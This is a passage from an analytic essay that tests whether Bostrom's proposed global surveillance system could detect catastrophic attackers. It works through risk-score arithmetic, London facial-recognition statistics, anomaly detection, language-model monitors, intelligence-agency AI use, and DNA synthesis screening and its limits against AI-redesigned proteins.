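Even a good risk score leaves much doubt about each person. Saunders and colleagues note that somebody at "very high risk" for homicide might have a risk of about 1 per cent a year. That is nearly 70 times the average in a city with 15 homicides per 100,000 residents a year, so the score is informative. If a score were equally informative about an apocalyptic residual of one person in a million, the people with the highest scores would each have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being a plotter. The score would have to be about 150 times more informative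 to reach the 1 per cent threshold that Bostrom mentions for preventive imprisonment.

Some criminologists reply that wrongly flagging a harmless person is a less serious mistake than overlooking a dangerous one, so police can sensibly act on low probabilities. That depends on what the police do next. It may be worth visiting or offering help to 99 people who did not need it in order to reach one who did, but the same odds would not justify sending them to prison.

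### Recognising wanted faces

Live facial recognition has a more limited task. Cameras film people as they pass, and software scores how similar each face is to each photograph on a watchlist. If a score is above a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person.

The Metropolitan Police's log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists about 295 uses of live facial recognition in London between 6 January and 16 October 2026, with watchlists of 14,900 to 18,800 people. The cameras scanned roughly 4.6 million faces, the software raised about 2,880 alerts, and officers made about 1,500 arrests. The force recorded 17 alerts as false, or about one for every 270,000 faces. That is much better than the rate assumed earlier, one false alarm per 10,000 days of monitoring, although the software scanned most people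 for only a moment.

Results from the year to September 2025 were similar. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Met reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported that eight of the ten people falsely matched were black. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. Even if 40 per cent of the people who walked past the cameras had been black, about three times the share in London's population, the chance of eight or more black people among ten false matches would be only about 1 per cent. The software might still be equally accurate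 on any given pair of faces. If black people were overrepresented on the watchlists, a black passer-by would be more likely to resemble someone on them.

The Met's log doesn't record how many wanted people walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, and the force can't work this out from its alerts. The false-alert rate depends partly on the chosen threshold, which was 0.64 for every deployment in the log. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more wanted people. A force could estimate the miss rate, which arrest totals don't measure, by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras at unannounced times.

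A trial at London railway stations shows that a detector's results can depend heavily on things other than false alerts. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At the Met's rate of about one alert for every 1,600 faces, the police would have expected about 300 alerts. They got one, and it was false. The trial cost more than £320,000 and led to no arrests from alerts. The watchlist may have been much shorter than the Met's, fewer wanted people may use those stations, or the cameras may have missed them. The number of alerts alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In a police trial in Western Australia, software from NEC, which also supplies the Met, raised 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces and led to 79 arrests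 in three months.

Anyone who wants to avoid these cameras usually can. British Transport Police announces its deployments, puts up signs and offers another route to people who want to avoid the scanning zone. The people it catches are therefore likely to be those who did not notice the signs, did not know they were wanted or did not expect a match, which would not describe a careful attacker. Bostrom's tags would close this gap, because people could take them off only in places that other sensors monitored.

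It is also unclear how much crime the cameras prevent. The Met used fixed cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests and one false alert from more than 470,000 people, and a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the area from the same months a year earlier. The force did not compare Croydon with a similar area without cameras, so other changes during the year could explain some or all of the fall. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The national police inspectorate has also suggested that forces do not collect the data needed to judge how useful facial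 recognition is in investigations.

### Why an unknown plotter is harder to find

Facial recognition works as well as it does partly because a court or detective has already done the difficult part, which is deciding who is wanted. The software only has to determine whether two images show the same face, and an officer can check a match within minutes by asking the person who they are. Engineers can train the software on photographs of anyone, since matching a wanted person's face is the same task as matching anyone else's, and one good photograph is enough to add someone to a watchlist.

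Software needs examples of plots to learn to recognise them. Banks can train programs to detect card fraud because customers report stolen cards every day, which confirms new cases. Plots to kill millions of people are so rare that even a generous count might find only ten well-documented ones. Recognising all ten would be weak evidence that a detector works, because one that missed a quarter of all plots would still have about a 6 per cent chance of doing so. The evidence would be weaker still if the developers had used the same ten cases to build the detector.

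If analysts tried to make up for the shortage by looking for shared habits in more data about the same ten plotters, such as their purchases, travel and messages, they would mostly find coincidences. Among 1,000 unrelated habits, each shared by half the population, they should expect about one to be common to all ten plotters by chance. They would have no eleventh case to test whether that habit was a coincidence.

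Interrupting plots doesn't necessarily produce good examples either. If police visit a man who has been buying unusual chemicals and he stops, he may have abandoned an attack or may have just been an embarrassed hobbyist. The Markup avoided this problem in Plainfield by leaving out every box that an officer had visited. But a state trying to stop all attacks could not leave some suspects alone to see which of them went ahead.

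The early steps of a plot are also mostly legal and ordinary. Somebody planning to make a pathogen would read papers, order equipment and practise growing cells, as thousands of students do every year. At that stage the plotter differs from the students in intention, which does not show in a purchase record and may not show in a video. Detection gets easier as the attack approaches and the acts become more specific, but less time remains to stop it. By contrast, whether a person is on a watchlist is decided before they reach the camera.

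Police records are a poor substitute for evidence about intentions because they reflect where police have looked. A neighbourhood that officers patrol heavily will have more recorded offences than a similar one they ignore, and software trained on those records will send more officers back there. The patrols then find more offences, which seem to confirm the forecast. The Markup studied Geolitica's forecasts for 38 jurisdictions and found that the software disproportionately sent officers to areas with more low-income, black and Latino residents.

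In preventing mass destruction, bias in police records would leave out many of the people most important to monitor. Chicago's model depended on networks of people whom the police had arrested together. Righetti estimates that the rate of attempts to make an epidemic virus is highest among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and a biologist who worked alone and had never been arrested would not appear in such a network. A detector trained on arrests would flag people with criminal records, few of whom could make a weapon of mass destruction.

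### Faster searches and direct observation

Defenders of these tools can fairly object to judging them by how well they predict crime, because much of their value lies in searching faster. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, has said that one in three registered sex offenders stopped in facial recognition operations was breaching their conditions, and that police had not been detecting those breaches, according to Biometric Update's *Head of Met Police makes case for LFR*. Before the cameras, officers would have had to find such people one at a time.

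The British government has created a National Centre for AI in Policing, known as Police.AI, to develop tools of this kind. It launched in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to 24 Канал. Ministers say that in an early trial, AI cut the time needed to review 800 hours of video in a kidnapping case to about three hours. This government figure measures only speed. A fair evaluation would also count the relevant moments that the software missed and a detective would have noticed. In *Police.AI*, RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, supports wider use of such tools but warns that results will require "more than a new name".

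Such speed would help a surveillance state once it had a lead. If an informant named a plotter, software could find his face in city-wide footage, trace his movements and identify the people he met. But in the kidnapping case, the police knew a crime had happened and had some idea what to look for. If a plot has produced no tip, victim or suspect, investigators have nothing to search for.

The defenders' more important argument is that observing acts directly provides far better evidence than predicting them from records. Geolitica's forecasts relied on past crimes and Chicago's scores on past arrests, whereas a camera on everyone's chest would film what people are doing. If one person in a million is a plotter, then for 1 per cent of flagged people to be plotters, an alarm would have to be about 10,000 times likelier to flag a plotter than a harmless person. No score built from arrest records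 comes near that ratio, but an alarm triggered by a single act could reach it if every plotter had to perform the act and only one harmless person in 10,000 ever did.

This is a good argument, and the failures in Plainfield and Chicago do little to weaken it. It depends on such acts existing, on designers knowing in advance what they are and on software recognising them reliably in video. The argument might hold for a weapon that requires a rare piece of equipment or an odd sequence of movements, but it would not hold for the "easy nukes" case, where the materials are metal, glass and a battery.

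### What carries over to a Panopticon

The scoring evidence applies most directly to the cheaper version of Bostrom's system, in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. The shortage of known plotters would make it harder to choose these people, just as it makes plots harder to detect. If the list covered 1 per cent of humanity, and its members were each 70 times likelier than average to be attackers, it would include about 5,700 of the 8,200 attackers assumed earlier. That would be an impressive result for a police force with limited staff, but the other 2,500 would never wear a tag, and a single release of a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

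To enforce its own rules, a Panopticon must find people who have taken off their tags or are wearing someone else's, and facial recognition could help. The London figures suggest that software can check the identities of millions of passers-by with very few false alarms, at least with good cameras and officers close by. The Croydon installation used 15 high-resolution cameras on a single high street, positioned to capture 80 pixels between a person's eyes, according to the supplier's account in Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras*. Capturing images of that quality in a farmhouse or a dark workshop would be a different engineering problem.

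Bostrom's system depends on software that classifies someone's activity as preparation for a catastrophe. Burglary forecasts, gun-violence risk scores and watchlist matches do not test that ability, so their record is not good evidence either way on whether the software would work. Officials might also struggle to judge it, as police do with their own tools. The Met can count its arrests and false alerts exactly, but not the wanted people its cameras missed. A Panopticon's managers would likewise not know whom they had missed until an attack succeeded.

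## Recognising a kind of attack that has not been seen before

The detectors considered so far look for something that people defined beforehand, such as a face on a watchlist or a type of crime in a police database. A black ball is a new invention, and the first person to misuse it may do things that no engineer thought to look for, so a surveillance system could fail even if all its tools worked perfectly.

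### The unspecified target

A new weapon may involve materials and movements that no narrow detector was designed to recognise. If one successful attack can devastate the world, a single attacker with such a weapon is enough to cause a catastrophe. A state could own many detectors, each perfect at its own task, and still have no defence against it.

Suppose the detectors catch everyone who uses a known method, but one attacker in 1,000 uses an unknown one. About eight of the 8,200 attackers assumed earlier would then succeed. That is a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, while the strict standard allows only about 1 in 816,000. The real share using unknown methods might be higher, because attackers who learned which methods the detectors covered would choose others. More reviewers would not help, because an unrecognised method raises no alarm for any of them to review.

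But parts of an attack may be familiar even when the weapon is new. Someone planning to destroy a city with an unfamiliar kind of bomb may still tell a friend, write a manifesto or take off his tag in a place where the rules forbid it. Detectors can pick up these signs without any information about the weapon. They would also have plenty of data. Bostrom points out that a Panopticon's cameras would capture everything people typed and had on their screens, so the authorities would not need to break encryption.

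Lane, Holmes and colleagues tested a detector of this kind at QinetiQ, a British defence company (*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, 2025). They collected 839 quotations by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians from Wikiquote. Software turned each quotation into a list of 512 numbers representing its meaning, and a classifier learned to sort the lists. It correctly detected attitudes associated with extremism 81 per cent of the time and with terrorism 97 per cent of the time.

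These are good results for such a small dataset, but quotations famous enough for Wikiquote are a poor sample of what people say at home. If the same classifier wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless people, it would flag about 31,000 of them for every attacker it found. It would also have little evidence about some members of Bostrom's residual, such as extortionists and people who only want to see what would happen, because they may have no ideology to express.

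Wright (2026), in *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, criticises systems that classify hate speech and violent manifestos for relying too much on past data. He looks instead for signs in people's language, including their metaphors, that their sense of self has merged with a group. This could work for an ideology that did not exist when he designed the method. But the method uses large language models, so it goes beyond narrow AI, and it cannot detect a plotter who keeps quiet.

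### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection software can be used to look for attacks that nobody can describe in advance. It learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of plots, which is a great advantage when so few exist. But it only works if attacks look unusual and harmless behaviour looks normal.

Almost everyone is unusual in some way, so a combination of facts can be unique to one person without being a sign of danger. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. In mobile phone data, four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of people.

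Suppose the software measures 1,000 unrelated features of each person's day, such as distance travelled or electricity used, and flags anyone with a value among the most extreme one in 10,000 for any feature. It would flag about 9.5 per cent of people each day, or 780 million. To get back to the 820,000 daily alarms assumed earlier, the engineers would have to flag only about one value in ten million for each feature, and the software would then miss an attack that was unusual but less extreme than that.

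Some attacks would not look unusual, since the bomb-maker's work in the "easy nukes" case could pass for a repair or a school experiment. The software also can't treat every new habit as suspicious, or it would flag everyone who took up a hobby. If a discovery became famous, thousands of curious people would start doing things that nobody had done the month before, and the attackers would be a small minority of the people behaving unusually.

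Anomaly detection is more promising where normal activity is limited and well documented, as in a factory that handles one material in fixed amounts, than across a whole society, which has no comparable baseline.

### Updating the detectors after a discovery

Detectors can be updated after a new weapon becomes known, as long as this happens before the first attacker finishes making it. Specialists could read new research, describe each dangerous method as soon as it appeared, and send the description to every detector.

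After a new method of attack is published, attackers can finish a weapon before the detectors recognise the method only if updating the detectors takes longer than building the weapon. If attempts begin at an even rate of about 22 a day, as in the earlier calculation, and the weapon takes six hours to make, about 310 attackers finish before an update that takes two weeks, and about 17 before one that takes a day. If the weapon takes a year to build, a delay of several months lets nobody through, provided the updated detectors can recognise work already under way, perhaps by searching stored recordings.

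Updating therefore works well against slow weapons but poorly against fast ones. Bostrom illustrates how short the warning could be by imagining a laboratory that publishes a scientific article and a blogger who explains a week later how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction.

One part of the delay has become much shorter. OpenAI has released two language models that label content according to whatever written policy a user gives them, as its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes. Users supply the policy when they run the model, so they can change it without retraining, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that a change takes hours rather than weeks.

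But someone has to notice that a finding is dangerous before anyone can write the new policy. In Bostrom's example, the laboratory's scientists may not have noticed, and the blogger is the first to recognise the danger. If a reader recognised it privately and said nothing, nothing would be announced to trigger an update.

Whoever writes the policy also faces Szilard's dilemma from the "easy nukes" story. A description precise enough to catch the method would teach the method to everyone who writes the description, reviews alarms with it or steals it. A vaguer description would reveal less but flag more harmless people.

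### Mapping technologies in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes predicting dangerous technologies before they are invented. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a nearly random process, like drawing balls from an urn. He suggests that researchers instead map possible technologies, as in the "tech tree" of a strategy game, where each invention requires certain earlier ones. They could then identify the dangerous branches, and governments could steer research away from them.

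Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. A driver whose car breaks down takes it to a mechanic instead of replacing every part or putting a sensor on each one. The mechanic knows roughly how the parts work together without having memorised the manufacturer's documentation. Ćirković argues that technology can always be mapped in this way, because engineers develop it in steps that they can explain, usually by reference to existing technologies. He also points to "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build.

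A good map would give narrow detectors the list of targets they lack, but it would have to be complete to protect the world against every black ball. Ćirković accepts that nobody is close to a comprehensive map. He answers the objection that the problem is too complex by arguing that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and the mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković concludes that sceptics must prove that mapping is impossible.

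These examples also count against him, because Wright and von Neumann were pioneers in the fields they misjudged. A government that wanted to map out future aircraft or computers would have asked people like them. A mechanic has an easier job, because someone else has already designed and built the car.

Ćirković gives a better example in a footnote. H. G. Wells predicted nuclear warfare in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which inspired Szilard 19 years later. So people can foresee a broad danger long before anyone knows how to create it. But nobody could have programmed a detector from the novel. Wells did not know whether a bomb would need a rare metal or only common materials such as glass, and in Bostrom's scenario the survival of civilization depends on that detail.

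To fill in such details, the mappers would have to discover the weapons themselves. Their map would be a catalogue of ways to destroy civilization, and anyone with access could leak it. A partial map would still be useful, especially in a field such as biotechnology, where experts already have some idea of the dangers. Detectors would miss fewer methods, but no one would know how many they still missed.

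### What general-purpose models can add

A good detective can recognise preparations for an attack without a list of possible weapons. If a man has said that his city deserves to burn, has spent a week reading articles about a newly discovered effect, and is now collecting the materials they mention, she can see that these facts together suggest an attack. General-purpose models give software some of this ability. They can interpret ordinary writing, speech and video in context, combine clues that mean little separately, and explain why the combination is suspicious.

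Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models combine weak clues by having them identify the people behind anonymous online profiles. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user, with the links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the identifications it made were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

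In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues searched a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles for the matching person. When they tuned each method so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, an older statistical technique found 0.1 per cent of the users and the language models found 45.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates, since searching without this step found only 4.4 per cent. A narrow program could have used any one of the clues if its designers had thought to include it, but the language models found useful clues in whatever people had written.

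The researchers warn that people who once linked their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who care about anonymity. They also gave every profile a true match, and note that most guesses would be wrong if matches were rare. At the 99 per cent setting, the models made about one wrong match for every 99 correct ones. If they made wrong guesses as often about people who had no match, and only one person in a million had a match, about one guess in 10,000 would be right. Intentions are harder to check than names, and a model that was only 99 times as likely to flag a plotter as a harmless person would reach only about a hundredth of the ratio of 10,000 calculated earlier.

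Using such models to examine everyone in the world daily would cost $3 trillion to $12 trillion a year, at $1 to $4 per person per examination, compared with $1.15 trillion for Bostrom's whole system. Prices may fall a long way, but TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that computing cost and delay can limit the continuous use of OpenAI's labelling models.

A cheaper arrangement, costing between $0.3 billion and $1.2 billion a year, would use narrow detectors to screen everyone and a general-purpose model to examine the 820,000 alarms they raise each day. It would reduce false alarms, but it would not solve the problem of the unspecified target, because the general-purpose model would have to screen everyone to catch a new method, and here it would examine only what the narrow detectors had flagged.

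Anthropic, an AI company, adopted a version of this approach to monitor the use of its own models. Its classifiers looked for specific harms and had difficulty detecting unanticipated risks. They also missed harm that appears only across many individually harmless acts, such as a click farm's fake clicks. The company therefore has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, and it uses the result alongside its classifiers. A Panopticon could summarise people's days in the same way, although a short summary might omit an important unusual detail.

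### Use and reliability in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies already use general-purpose models, mostly to help staff read and write faster. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human was involved in writing it. Ellis expects that AI "coworkers" will help with basic tasks and that staff will eventually run teams of AI agents, but he said AI would not do analysts' thinking for them.

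The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. All 18 US intelligence agencies use its Osiris platform, which summarises large amounts of public information, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model on a top-secret network. Less is known about Britain. The campaign group Privacy International had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements for *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. It concluded that agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, almost entirely in secret.

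The FBI's public tip line is closer to threat assessment. It receives four to five thousand calls and emails a day, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Keys on AI Enhanced Capabilities for Law Enforcement*. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) describes AI tools that transcribe the calls, summarise the threats, compare them with other open cases and score each tip so that staff see the most threatening first. An FBI official told MeriTalk that a person still assesses every tip. FedScoop reports that documents about the scoring tool refer to mistakes it can make.

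FBI director Kash Patel says this system helped prevent a massacre at a North Carolina school. If so, the AI moved a warning up a queue after somebody had already noticed the danger and called. Patel also says AI translates with 80 per cent accuracy, which lets linguists concentrate on the other 20 per cent. They can do that only if they know which 20 per cent is wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't show that they do.

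Independent measurements are scarce, and their results are mixed. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI and publicly available information, describes one system that cited its sources correctly 96 per cent of the time. In another study, models working through the stages of an analyst's job could draft structured text, but none wrote acceptable reports when it had to work out who was behind a complex cyberattack. The survey found no system that fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which requires that every claim has a traceable source, confidence levels match the evidence, disagreements between sources are visible and an analyst checks for errors. Newer models may do better, but they would need to improve greatly to meet the miss rates calculated earlier.

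Errors that sound plausible are particularly dangerous in this work. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. An explanation is more useful to a monitoring officer than a bare risk score because she can check it against the video. But if three officers read the same persuasive explanation of why a workbench is harmless, their judgements are no longer independent, and most of the benefit of having three reviewers is lost.

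People under surveillance produce the words and images that the model interprets, so they can try to mislead it. Some will learn what it flags and avoid those things, others will try to make their activity look innocent, and a few may try to make an enemy look guilty. Narrow detectors can be misled too, but a model that takes context into account gives a deceiver more ways to influence its output.

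None of this evidence shows that a general-purpose model would recognise preparations for a weapon that nobody had described. This is hard to test, because testers would need a weapon that they knew about and the model did not. They could train a model only on texts from before a past discovery and see whether it understood the experiments that led to it. But there are few such cases, and success in all of them would be weak evidence for a miss rate as low as 1 in 816,000.

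### A general-purpose model with only one task

A state might reply that a general-purpose model becomes a narrow tool if it does only one job. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) did something similar in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, further training three open language models to judge whether a message was life-threatening. The models outperformed older text-classification methods, including on datasets where threatening messages were rare.

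OpenAI's labelling models have a broader purpose, since they can apply any written policy, but they only assign labels. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for cases where a clear explanation matters more than speed. The first two conditions fit a search for unprecedented plots well.

Their accuracy is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which the models applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, scored 43.2 per cent, according to Maginative. This scoring is so strict that, with five policies and unrelated errors, a model that got each label right 86 per cent of the time would score only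 about 47 per cent. Even so, 86 per cent would be far too low for this purpose. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, as TechInformed reports.

Giving a model a single task limits what it receives and produces, but the model may still need broad knowledge to do the task. "Does this photograph match that one?" and "Is this person preparing to kill thousands of people by any means?" are both single questions, but answering the second may require knowledge of chemistry, slang, humour and why people do terrible things. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how narrow a system is, and a state that relied on a general-purpose model to answer the second question would no longer be using only narrow AI. The state could also redirect that model to a different target by rewriting a paragraph of instructions,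 whereas a face-matching program can only match faces.

### Understanding, autonomy and superintelligence

A task can require general understanding, which covers many subjects and situations, without requiring an AI that acts on its own or is cleverer than any human. A system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a person's approval. A model could understand a great deal and still do nothing except write a note to an officer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term superintelligence for systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

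Detection mainly needs general understanding, but it also needs some autonomy, since a monitor may have to look up a person's earlier purchases or recordings before deciding whether to raise an alarm, much as Lermen and colleagues' agent searched the web by itself. Officers could keep the power to question people and send police. But they would review only the alarms, so each day the software would clear 99.99 per cent of humanity without anyone checking. A system that watches eight billion people needs at least this much autonomy, however its human officers are organised.

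Recognising a new kind of attack does not require superintelligence if the method is already public. Most of the attackers in Bostrom's scenario follow published instructions rather than inventing the method. If a model interpreted those instructions as quickly as the fastest attacker, it could recognise the danger of combining glass, metal and a battery. It would still have to distinguish the attackers from the many harmless people who had read the same instructions.

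An inventor who kept the method secret would be much harder to catch. The monitor would have to recognise an unfamiliar apparatus as a weapon, which might mean repeating the discovery. Rutherford, who thought that energy from the atom was moonshine, could have watched someone assemble Szilard's imaginary bomb without realising what it was. The inventor's words or behaviour might reveal his intentions, but if he hid them carefully, even an AI that knew as much as the best living scientists might miss him.

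There would be few such people. If 1,000 people in the world were capable of the discovery, and one person in a million belonged to the residual, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 0.1 per cent. But with Righetti's estimate for biologists, about 15 attempts per million people over 50 years, the chance would be 1.5 per cent, already more than the 1 per cent risk that the strict standard allows for the whole system.

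## Monitoring materials, laboratories and services instead of people

Governments could monitor the things an attacker has to obtain, instead of using detectors like those discussed so far to monitor people and infer their plans. A chokepoint is a material, service or facility that an attacker must use and that few providers control. For a real nuclear bomb, the chokepoint is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. No terrorist group is known to have had one.

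Bostrom recommends similar checks in biotechnology as partial protection against a limited set of black balls. He suggests vetting and monitoring staff in certain kinds of laboratory, licensing amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines. Public health agencies can also look for new pathogens in sewage and patients' samples, and AI companies can look for dangerous requests to their models.

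Screening DNA orders, vetting staff and blocking AI requests can all stop an attack before it happens. Sequencing samples detects a pathogen only once it is spreading, so it can speed up the response but cannot prevent the release.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that makes it. Companies that screen orders first compare both the DNA sequence and the protein it encodes with databases of known pathogens and toxins, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains that staff also check who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible. They then fill, delay or reject the order.

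Many gene synthesis companies voluntarily screen the DNA orders they receive. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to promote common standards, and it now has 34 members, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports a test of the screening software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared 999 unlabelled DNA fragments, about half from dangerous genes in regulated pathogens and the rest from harmless microbes. It sent them to the developers of four screening tools and ran two more tools itself.

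Each of the six tools recognised at least 95 per cent of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97 per cent of all fragments correctly. A majority vote among them would have made no mistakes. On average, the tools missed about 1.5 per cent of dangerous fragments and wrongly flagged about 1.1 per cent of harmless ones. But NIST had deliberately chosen clear cases, and several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that make the tools.

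Such a false-alarm rate would be unworkable for monitoring people, but companies receive far fewer DNA orders than there are people to watch. If they received ten million orders a year and flagged as many as one in ten, staff would review about 2,700 a day, compared with 820,000 alarms a day in the calculation for the Panopticon. Mistakes also do less harm, because a wrongly flagged biologist has to send some paperwork, whereas a wrongly flagged person wearing a tag might get a visit from the police. However, Laird and colleagues warn that too many false alarms tire reviewers, who may then overlook a real one.

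A miss rate of 1.5 per cent is far above the strict limit of 1 in 816,000, but the two aren't directly comparable because the miss rate is for single fragments. A dangerous gene usually contains several, and one flagged fragment is enough to hold up an order. Having several fragments helps less if the software tends to miss them together. Laird and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to different definitions of a dangerous sequence or different search methods, either of which could affect neighbouring fragments in the same way.

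### Proteins redesigned by AI

Since the databases contain known sequences, software may not recognise a dangerous protein that someone has rewritten. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in Science, tested whether AI could do the rewriting. The researchers used open-source design software to create variants of hazardous proteins that might still work. They produced more than 75,000, according to *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* from WBHM, an Alabama public radio station.

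*‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one screening tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants. The researchers and the toolmakers then wrote patches, which raised the average detection rate to 72 per cent. Many of the variants would probably not work, however. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the patched tools caught 97 per cent of those that computer models rated likelier to work.

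The remaining 3 per cent may overstate the danger, because those ratings are predictions and the team did not make the proteins. A later laboratory experiment with harmless proteins suggested that the design software may not be good enough to produce variants that both work and escape the patched tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment among its reasons for confidence in current screening.

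Their own test checked whether four patched tools could recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of DNA. Two did so reliably with pieces as short as 50 letters, and the other two improved after upgrades. At that length, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A company that bought one of the weaker tools would therefore be less well protected than competitors with stronger ones, and might not know it.

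The tools flag sequences that resemble known threats, so they would fail if AI could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Wittmann and colleagues think current design software largely cannot do this. Programs that predict what a sequence does would be a better defence, but none is ready for companies to use.

Nobody knows how long current screening tools will be good enough. In April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. Five months later, researchers published the first working genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria, according to *ADAPT* (2026), a proposal for a programme to detect AI-designed threats. Those genomes still closely resembled a natural one, so screening software could have recognised them.

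*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) also raises the possibility that a harmful construct might not come from a pathogen. Screening therefore shares the weakness of other narrow detectors against threats that nobody has specified. Customer checks partly make up for this, since an order from an unknown person with no laboratory looks odd whatever the sequence is. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) treats these checks as an independent safeguard that cannot replace sequence screening.

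### Which companies have to screen

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. The Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump cancelled that requirement by executive order in mid-2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged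 orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the software and the suppliers by trying to evade their screening. Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover companies, individuals and laboratories that use only private money. Suppliers that serve only these customers have little reason to pay for screening, as NTI points out, and a future president could revise the policy. Two bills in Congress could close the gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one of them, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June, researchers, technologists and former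 White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter's supporters include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November.

The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to the United States.

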